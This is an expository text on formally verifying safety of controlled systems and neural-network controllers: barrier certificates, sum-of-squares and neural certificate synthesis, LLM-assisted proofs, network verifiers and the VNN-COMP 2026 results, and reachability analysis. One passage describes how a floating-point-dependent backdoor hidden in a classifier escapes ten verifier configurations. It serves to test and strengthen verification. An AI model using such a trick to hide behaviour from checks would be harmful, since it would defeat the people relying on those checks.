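A barrier certificate is about a closed loop whose controller is already fixed. A control barrier function leaves the controller open and states which inputs are safe in each state. The literature flips the sign, so h = −φ is positive in safe states, like the car's margin. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it by the requirement that every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one available input for which

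h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh for some positive κ. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero. Any controller that always picks one of these inputs, and varies smoothly enough with the state, keeps h from becoming negative, provided the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among them, so the same condition can filter the outputs of a learned controller at runtime.

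For the car, m' = −v(1 + a/B), and the condition m' ≥ −κm becomes

**a ≤ B(κm/v − 1).**

At m = 0 the condition permits only full braking. With B = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s and κ = 2 per second, it permits the full acceleration of 2 m/s² when m is at least 14 m, which means the car is at least 54 m from the obstacle. The induction proof required 54.35 m, and a car that accelerates for half a second from 54 m and then brakes fully hits the obstacle at about 1.9 m/s. This happens because the condition assumes a controller that adjusts its input continuously, while this one decides only every half second. Wang and colleagues point out that safety between two decisions needs separate treatment in practice.

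### When the actuators are too weak

The margin m is a valid control barrier function only because the brakes can deliver B. On the wet road of the earlier example, they deliver only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, m is zero and the condition requires a ≤ −5 m/s², so software that searches for a permitted input finds none.

By then the collision has been certain for some time. At 45 m the formula still allows any braking harder than 2.5 m/s², which the car can manage, but it needs 50 m to stop on the wet road. To guarantee safety, there must therefore be an admissible input in every state of the safe set, not just the present one, and on the wet road m does not meet this requirement.

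The remedy is to shrink the safe set until the actuators can keep the state inside it. For the car, recomputing m with a braking power of 4 is enough. For other systems, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a construction that intersects the original safe set with further sets until the available inputs can keep the remaining inner set invariant.

A similar construction for the car can require more distance than necessary if the function is poorly chosen. Suppose we start with the plain distance, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the controller cannot influence it directly. We can instead require v ≤ κd, so that the maximum allowed speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Staying within this limit takes braking of up to κv. With dry brakes and a top speed of 20 m/s, κ can be at most 0.25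 per second, so the car has to stay at least 80 m away at top speed, compared with 40 m when using the margin m.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Wang and colleagues discuss alongside control barrier functions, finds the largest possible safe set. It gives each state a value equal to the smallest distance from danger that will occur if the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible. If the value is negative, no controller can keep the system safe from that state. For the car, the best policy is full braking and the value is exactly m, so no other certificate could allow the car closer. For most systems, a computer has to approximate the value on a grid of states. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for systems with few state variables and known equations, and use it for a car on a race track, modeled with five state variables.

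### Searching with sums of squares

Prajna and Jadbabaie also showed how a computer can find φ. They restrict φ to polynomials of a chosen degree with unknown coefficients, and each condition becomes a claim that some polynomial is never negative. Such claims are NP-hard to decide, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They ask instead for something stronger, that the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for these sums efficiently. The room's certificate has such a proof:

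- Start: −φ = (1 − x²) + 1.25
- Unsafe set: φ = (x² − 4) + 1.75
- Motion: −φ − φ' = (x − w)² + (0.25 − w²) + 2

Every bracket is either a square or a quantity that is nonnegative under the problem's assumptions, which are |x| ≤ 1 at the start, |x| ≥ 2 in the unsafe set and |w| ≤ 0.5. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the three lines, and the last one proves φ' ≤ −φ. In larger problems, the solver may also multiply the quantities from the assumptions by sums of squares that it finds.

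The method works best when the conditions are convex, meaning that the average of two certificates is also a certificate. The condition φ' ≤ 0 is convex, and so is φ' ≤ λφ if λ is fixed in advance. A condition that applies only where φ = 0 is not convex, and Prajna and Jadbabaie handle that case with an iterative search.

The search can miss certificates that exist. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains*, consider dx/dt = x, with starting states given by x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states by x ≤ −1. The function −x is a valid certificate. To confirm the starting condition, the solver would have to write x as a sum of squares plus x³ times another sum of squares. This is impossible because any such expression with a term in x also has a constant term. They prove that on bounded domains, sum-of-squares conditions can capture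 every polynomial certificate.

Rounding is a more practical danger, because semidefinite solvers work with approximate numbers. In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Panja and Platzer (2025) give an example of a wrong certificate from such a solver. The usual remedy is to check the certificate afterwards with exact algebra, but this check may run out of time. Panja and Platzer instead compute the certificate together with an algebraic witness of its validity, convert the numbers to exact fractions and check the witness. They demonstrate this method on four small examples.

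### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can represent shapes that a low-degree polynomial cannot. The usual procedure alternates between a program that trains a network to satisfy the conditions at sample states and one that searches the whole region for a violation. Each violation becomes a new training example, and the cycle ends when the search proves that no violations remain. FOSSIL and SynNBC work this way.

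Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, merge the two programs into one. In ordinary training, zero loss means only that the network behaves well at the sampled points. They pass whole sets of states through the network and compute a range that is certain to contain every output. The loss has three parts, each of which is zero only when a condition holds with certainty:

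- the lowest possible φ over the unsafe set is positive;
- the highest possible φ over the starting set is at most zero;
- the highest possible φ' is negative on every piece of a covering of the boundary φ = 0.

The boundary moves whenever training changes the network, so the program covers it again by splitting the state space into pieces and discarding those that cannot contain any of the boundary. When the total loss reaches zero, training stops and the proof is complete, assuming the code computes the ranges correctly.

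The method succeeded in all 130 runs on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten random initialisations for each system. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds, and the table gives them for some of the systems. PRoTECT, the fourth tool, uses sums of squares.

| System | States | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s | 0.8 s |
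| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70% success) | 6.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80% success) | 25.6 s | 67.8 s |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 16.9 s |
| Exponential terms | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | unsupported | unsupported |

On the linear systems, PRoTECT's time grows about ninefold with every two added states, which illustrates how poorly sum-of-squares methods scale with dimension. FOSSIL is much faster on the last system, so set-based training is not always the best choice.

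The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. A network with a single linear layer solved the four-state linear system every time, but never solved the system with exponential terms within 10,000 rounds of training. Deeper networks could solve the system with exponential terms, but they succeeded on the four-state system in only 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. If a run never reaches zero loss, the system could still be either safe or unsafe.

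Certificates can also prove safety when the controller is a neural network. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a spacecraft docking with another under a speed limit that decreases as it approaches, reaching 0.2 m/s at the target. They used a neural certificate to obtain a trained controller that provably obeys the limit. Several methods that try to enclose all the reachable states failed on the same problem.

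### Thousands of states, if the system preserves order

All these systems have fewer than ten state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles up to 13,659 by exploiting monotonicity. A system is monotone if raising any part of the state or the input never lowers any part of the next state. Motorway traffic can be monotone, because more cars now never means fewer cars a moment later. The method also requires that raising any part of an unsafe state always gives another unsafe state, as happens when states are unsafe because some quantity is too high.

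They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. Such a certificate takes little computation to check. We divide the states into boxes and first evaluate φ at the lowest corner of each box. If φ is above the threshold there, it is above the threshold throughout the box and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we take one step from the highest corner. No state in the box can lead to a higher value of φ than this one, so if φ is below the threshold after the step, the whole box is safe. The check therefore uses at most two corners per box, although each box contains infinitely many states. A simulator can compute the steps, so we don't need to know the system's equations.

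For a model of competing or cooperating species with two state variables, the new method found a certificate in 5.2 seconds, while two other methods took 47.5 and 85.9 seconds. With three or more variables, neither of the other two produced a certificate, and the new method took about a minute with 2,000 variables. The largest system, a network of coupled oscillators modelled on a power grid, took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulated samples. A motorway model with 1,000 segments took nine minutes, using k-induction with k = 50,000. A biological model with 1,000 variables took the longest, at nearly four hours.

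These sizes depend on monotonicity, which Alavi and colleagues assume from knowledge of the system and do not test. If one quantity inhibits another, the two corners no longer bound what happens between them, and the certificate no longer proves safety. Other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, but the experiments with thousands of states use systems that are already monotone. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states only if the number of boxes does not grow with the number of states. The algorithm may also stop without an answer.

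### Letting a language model propose the function

The conditions determine whether φ is valid, so it doesn't matter where φ came from. The same is true of loop invariants suggested by language models. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the plant has inputs, another for the controller. The system turns the proposal into a list of exact conditions and tests them at sample states, which quickly eliminates bad proposals. Proposals that pass go to solvers or to Lean, where a small program checks every step of a proof.

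A second agent writes the Lean proofs. It can change the proof but not the statement, and the system rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which can make up to five proposals. Cao, Song and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply the safety or stability they are meant to establish, which guards against gaps like the one that x³ exposed.

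In one example, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model first proposed x₁² + x₂² − 1 (written with the sign used for φ) and a controller whose inputs stay within their limits. Solvers quickly confirmed the input limits and the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets. The boundary condition contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The Lean agent failed twice, on a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument, and then proved that φ falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle φ = 0.

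LLM2Cert solved 81 of 105 test problems, including stability as well as safety problems. Without feedback to the model, it solved 63. It solved 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. It solved 8 of the 14 new high-dimensional problems that the researchers constructed.

Of the 81 successful certificates, 41 involved only polynomials. Solvers alone verified all 41, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone verified 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes for each. The first Lean proof failed for 26 conditions. The agent repaired 21 of these proofs when it received a structured account of the error, but only one when it was told just that the proof had failed.

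Together, five older tools could attempt 51 of the problems. They reported solving 19, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao, Song and colleagues checked the exact conditions. Of the other eight, some had relied on a numerical tolerance, and four came from a sum-of-squares method. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 but failed to solve two that the older tools had reported solving.

Its 81 certificates involve 296 conditions, and Lean checked the proofs of 43. The other 253 rest on a solver's report that no counterexample exists, which is weaker evidence because a bug in the solver could let a wrong certificate through.

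## Checking a trained network over all its inputs

A safety proof for a car controlled by a neural network requires facts about the network that hold over whole ranges of inputs, for example that it brakes fully whenever the obstacle is within 50 m and the speed is at least 20 m/s. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove such facts. The user supplies a region of inputs, a condition on the output, and a network with fixed weights. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every input in the region, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

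### Bounds for a braking network

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written ReLU(z). Here is a controller for the car with two such neurons:

s = 0.5d − v − 5

a = −5 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 7)

If s is negative, both neurons output 0 and the car brakes at 5 m/s². As s rises from 0 to 7, the acceleration rises from −5 to 2 m/s². Above 7, the second neuron cancels any further increase, so the acceleration stays at 2 m/s². A person can see that the network never commands more than this. Suppose a program has to prove it for distances from 40 to 50 m and speeds from 10 to 20 m/s.

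The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Here s lies between 20 − 20 − 5 = −5 and 25 − 10 − 5 = 10. The first neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 10, and the second's between 0 and 3. The acceleration is at most −5 + 10 − 0 = 5 and at least −5 + 0 − 3 = −8.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For the acceleration to be 5, the first neuron would have to output 10, which requires s = 10, while the second outputs 0, which requires s ≤ 7. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it cannot rule out this combination. The looseness can build up from one layer to the next.

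Linear bounds keep the dependence on s. Between −5 and 10, the graph of ReLU(s) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(s) ≤ ⅔(s + 5). The graph of ReLU(s − 7) lies on or above the line α(s − 7) for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = ⅔,

a ≤ −5 + ⅔(s + 5) − ⅔(s − 7) = 3.

The terms in s cancel, and the bound drops from 5 to 3. Slopes of α = 0 and α = 1 give looser bounds of 5 and 7. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, adjusts such slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

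The bound is still not 2, because a straight line cannot follow the bend in a ReLU. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Splitting at s = 7 gives:

- If s ≥ 7, both neurons are active and a = −5 + s − (s − 7) = 2.
- If s ≤ 7, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 7, so a ≤ 2.

A verifier can also split the input region by speed. From 10 to 15 m/s, s is never negative, so the first neuron's output is s, and a ≤ −5 + s − (s − 7) = 2. From 15 to 20 m/s, s is at most 5 and a is at most 0. These two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

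If n neurons can be either active or inactive within the region, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, but in practice good bounds settle many cases without further splitting. A verifier's speed depends largely on how tight its bounds are and how well it chooses its splits.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Guy Katz and colleagues published an early verifier of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues explain how it works in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It first sets aside the ReLU equations and gives the remaining constraints, which are linear, to a solver. If they have no solution, there is no counterexample and the property is proved. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU equations, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Reluplex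 splits one neuron into its active and inactive cases and repeats the process on each.

Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A typical property is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. With 300 neurons, there are in principle 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

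The usual benchmark checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved all 186, and the overall winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors, and developers have had years to tune their tools to this benchmark. Still, for networks of this size, a manufacturer could now repeat all the checks after every retraining.

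The property holds in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found inputs that violate it.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and the regular track consists of those that at least half of the participants vote for. In 2026 it contained 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks include image classifiers, power-grid models and aircraft controllers. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 if it gives up. Each benchmark counts equally towards the total.

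The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks for 2025. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
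| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
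| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in some of these only one pixel could vary. It solved 38 of 60 instances for a set of much smaller image classifiers, which the proposer chose partly because current methods fail on them. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45.

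Vibecheck came second, and AI wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the known techniques, including adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The same laboratory's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor. (Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, several of whom enter tools. The results and scoring scripts are public.)

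In the earlier examples of AI-assisted proof, a separate program checked the language model's suggestions. With Vibecheck, the AI wrote the checking program itself, so a mistake in that code could produce a false proof. The competition found no incorrect results among Vibecheck's 3,108 answers, which is encouraging and a better record than that of most tools written by people, but it may have missed some mistakes.

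The last column of the table needs care for the same reason, because it also counts cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but did not supply a valid counterexample. Agate's 955 failures come largely from a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which is not dangerous in the way a false proof is.

The entries in the proofs column also differ in strength. SobolBox samples the network at many points and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer says that its "proofs" are only high-confidence guesses. It still made 115 of these guesses on the ACAS Xu properties without a mistake. NNV and n2v also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

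For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the organisers check by running the network on the proposed counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, they accept the reported proof. This rule led to an odd result on a benchmark of 200 instances about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. ACT reported a proof for all 200, α,β-CROWN for 123, and no other tool for more than 111. ACT got full marks and its proofs may well be correct, but on another set of image classifiers it solved only a quarter of the instances, against 80% for α,β-CROWN. A false proof would be hard to expose on the vision transformer benchmark because its proposers had already removed most images with an easily found counterexample.

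The verifier Marabou reported a 100% success rate on a vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, but the result later turned out to be unsound (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

### Testing verifiers on questions with known answers

Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks that contain known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier could not find the planted inputs with a quick search. They kept only the counterexamples that two strong attacks failed to find, one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these instances is wrong.

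Three established verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for two networks that average neighbouring values in an image. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for three other networks, including a vision transformer for which it claimed to prove all ten false properties. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

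α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a software library that assumed the averaging windows never overlap, and it silently computed wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed it. An engineer who ran both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree on a false proof. This is the same weakness that undermined majority voting among separately written programs, and here the cause is easy to see, because the two tools shared code.

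The organisers of VNN-COMP now include benchmarks with known answers. One turns 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, made 14 errors. In a new set based on the idea of hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN made its only error of the competition and NeuralSAT made eight.

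A verifier can also fail to prove a property that holds, or report a violation that does not exist. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) generate networks for which a short mathematical argument proves the property. One of their constructions works like the braking network above. It subtracts one ReLU from another that has the same input plus a larger constant, so the difference is never negative. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately cannot prove this. Adding more such pairs can make the instance harder to verify without changing the right answer.

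In another construction, the first layer maps the whole input region to a single point, so the network's output is constant over that region, however large the remaining layers are. Tests of this kind exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples slightly outside the specified input region, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to lie exactly within the region. They still allow a discrepancy of 0.0001 in the output, but a counterexample that relies on this tolerance no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

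### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Verifiers usually model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but the network in the vehicle computes with rounded ones. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in that format and to 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32 bits. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on the software and on how many inputs they process together.

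Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above, and used its output to trigger a hidden change in behaviour. The classifier was 98% accurate at one precision and 0.1% accurate at the other. They ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on several such networks. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision, and all ten missed the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. (That last backdoor never went off in any of the eight computing environments they tried, though a different order of addition would set it off.)

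Someone has to plant such a backdoor on purpose, so the attack matters most to a buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. In a network without one, rounding normally shifts the output only slightly. A proven bound of 2.1 m/s² on the braking network's output should still hold after rounding, but a bound of exactly 2 might not. Certainty requires bounding the rounding error as well.

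Szász and colleagues describe when the problem is manageable, though they do not offer a verifier that solves it. If the deployed computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and apply the same rounding rules, so its bounds hold for the real computation. A car or aircraft computer that runs one fixed program is much closer to meeting this condition than a data centre is. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error.

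### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists may involve thousands of cases, and usually the only evidence for it is the verifier's answer. Some verifiers now also output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

Take the case s ≤ 7 of the braking network, and write h for the first neuron's output. A state in which the network commands at least 2.1 m/s² would have to satisfy h ≤ 7, a = h − 5 and a ≥ 2.1. Then

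(7 − h) + (h − 5 − a) + (a − 2.1) = −0.1.

The first and third brackets cannot be negative and the second is zero, so their sum cannot be −0.1, and no such state exists. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the right multipliers (here all 1) may take a lot of searching, but checking them takes only addition.

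Marabou can record a proof as a tree, with a split at each branching point and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that every branch ends in a contradiction. Marabou's original checker used ordinary rounded arithmetic and had not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker that uses exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They also proved in Imandra that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is no counterexample.

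They ran the new checker on 276 proofs about a network that predicts vehicle collisions and 180 about a robot controller, and it accepted all of them. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to find a proof, and the checker took about 25 seconds to check it. The networks are small, with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons, and they left proofs larger than 5 megabytes out of the test.

This removes the need to trust Marabou's code, and the same approach would work for a verifier written by AI. It does not account for rounding in the vehicle's computations, because the proof still assumes the network is computed exactly. Competitions for ordinary software verifiers already require checkable witnesses for proofs in many categories. VNN-COMP requires them only for counterexamples, though Ladner and colleagues name proofs as a long-term goal.

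### From the network to the vehicle

Even a correct proof about the deployed network covers only a single calculation. We proved that the braking network never commands more than 2 m/s², but a network that always commands exactly 2 m/s² also has this property, and the car it controls would hit the obstacle. The ACAS Xu properties likewise concern the advice for one configuration of two aircraft, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires analyzing the closed loop.

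The region of inputs checked may also be far smaller than the range the vehicle will encounter. One benchmark checks that an indoor robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

A network property contributes to a safety proof if it matches an assumption of that proof. The induction proof for the car covers any controller that brakes fully whenever the distance is below the threshold for safe acceleration. One could divide the states below this threshold into small boxes and use a verifier to check whether the network brakes fully in each. The braking network fails this test. When the car is 50 m from the obstacle and moving at 19.5 m/s, it is below the threshold of 52 m, but s is 0.5 and the network brakes at only 4.5 m/s². This violates the rule but is not yet dangerous, because half a second later the car is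 40.8 m from the obstacle and needs 29.8 m to stop. The failed check means only that this proof does not apply to the network.

The benchmark "cersyve" goes further by including the whole safety argument in the verification problem. It combines the controller, a neural safety certificate like those of the previous section, and the equations of motion into one larger network. The verifier must show, for every state in a bounded state space, that the certified states satisfy the safety constraint and that the system never leaves them. Most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of a few inputs or part of the state space.

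The 2026 competition used 12 such instances, from control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Three other tools found all six counterexamples but produced no proofs.

Such a proof covers the vehicle's motion over time, but only as the equations in the combined network describe it. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small drone, those equations are themselves a neural network, which the benchmark's proposers trained to approximate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each completed 68 proofs on this benchmark. To apply those proofs to the drone itself, an engineer would also have to bound the network's approximation error.

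## Computing where a learned controller can take the system

Reachability analysis examines the network and the plant together. It takes a set of starting states and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from them, and possibly others. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, no run from those starting states can reach one.

### Ten decisions of the braking network

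The braking network from the previous section computes s = 0.5d − v − 5 and commands a = −5 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 7). Suppose it decides every half second, and the car starts 50 to 52 m from the obstacle at 19 to 20 m/s. The simplest analysis works like this:

1. Enclose the states in a box, which is a range for each state variable.
2. Enclose the network's outputs for all states in the box, using bound propagation.
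3. Advance the plant, by computing a new box that contains every state the car can be in at the next decision.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new box.

In the first cycle s lies between 0 and 2, so the acceleration lies between −5 and −3 m/s². Half a second later the speed is between 19 − 2.5 = 16.5 and 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 m/s, and the distance is between 40.4 and 43.1 m. The car never reverses, so its distance is smallest at the end of each cycle, and checking the distance at those moments is enough. For most systems the tool must also enclose the states between decisions. After ten cycles every car in the box is standing still, between 5.1 and 15.9 m from the obstacle, which proves that none of them hits it.

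Every car actually stops between 10 and 12.3 m from the obstacle, so the final box is nearly five times too wide. The error begins in the first cycle, when the true speeds after half a second are 17 to 18 m/s. To slow to 16.5 m/s, a car would have to start at 19 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², but the network brakes that hard only for the car that starts at 50 m and 20 m/s. In the next cycle, the tool must also bound the network's output for the states that no car reaches. In one of these states, s is slightly above zero, so the tool must allow for weaker braking, although every real car is braking fully.

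Suppose the car has to stop at least 6 m short of the obstacle. Every run meets this requirement with 4 m to spare, but the box extends down to 5.1 m, so the tool returns "unknown", which is not evidence of either danger or safety. The engineer can split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each separately, or use a shape that fits the reachable states more closely than a box does.

### Zonotopes, Taylor models and grids

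A zonotope is a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, where each multiplier ranges from −1 to 1. The starting states of the car are d = 51 + λ₁ and v = 19.5 + 0.5λ₂. For these states the network's output is a = −4 + 0.5λ₁ − 0.5λ₂, and substituting it into the equations of motion gives the states at the next decision:

d = 41.75 + 0.9375λ₁ − 0.1875λ₂

v = 17.5 + 0.25λ₁ + 0.25λ₂

The speed now ranges from 17 to 18 m/s, which is exact. Both lines contain the same multipliers, so the set still records which distances go with which speeds. It also shows that s is at most −1.06 at the next decision, so every car brakes fully. Linear operations turn zonotopes into zonotopes, so computing with them takes little computation. Where a ReLU bends or the plant's equations are nonlinear, the tool uses a linear approximation and adds terms to cover its error. These terms can accumulate, so even zonotopes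 may grow too large.

A Taylor model instead describes the states by a polynomial in time and the multipliers, and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For the car, the polynomial is exact. For a jet engine model with a cubic term, *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of up to about 0.03 after one control period, for a variable that starts between −0.3 and 0.3.

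The grid that Hamilton–Jacobi analysis uses quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, the car, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 points, a system with five needs ten billion, and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴. The amount of computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but it grows only polynomially for many methods that propagate sets, as Hellwig and colleagues point out. However, a grid can represent safe sets with shapes that a zonotope or an ellipsoid would only approximate.

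### What four tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers closed loops with neural network controllers. In 2026 four tools were run on 12 benchmarks in this category, using the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The organisers don't rank the tools. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons. The table gives selected results, with each tool's computing time. A dash means the tool reported no result.

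| Benchmark and period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Airplane, 2 s | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network, 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
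| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down. The trained controller has to keep a distance of 10 m plus the distance its own car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for five seconds.

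The airplane controller must keep the sideways drift and three angles within limits for two seconds, but it fails. CORA first simulates random runs. When one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with enclosures, because numerical errors in an ordinary simulation could show a violation that isn't real. JuliaReach found a violation within the first 0.7 seconds of flight.

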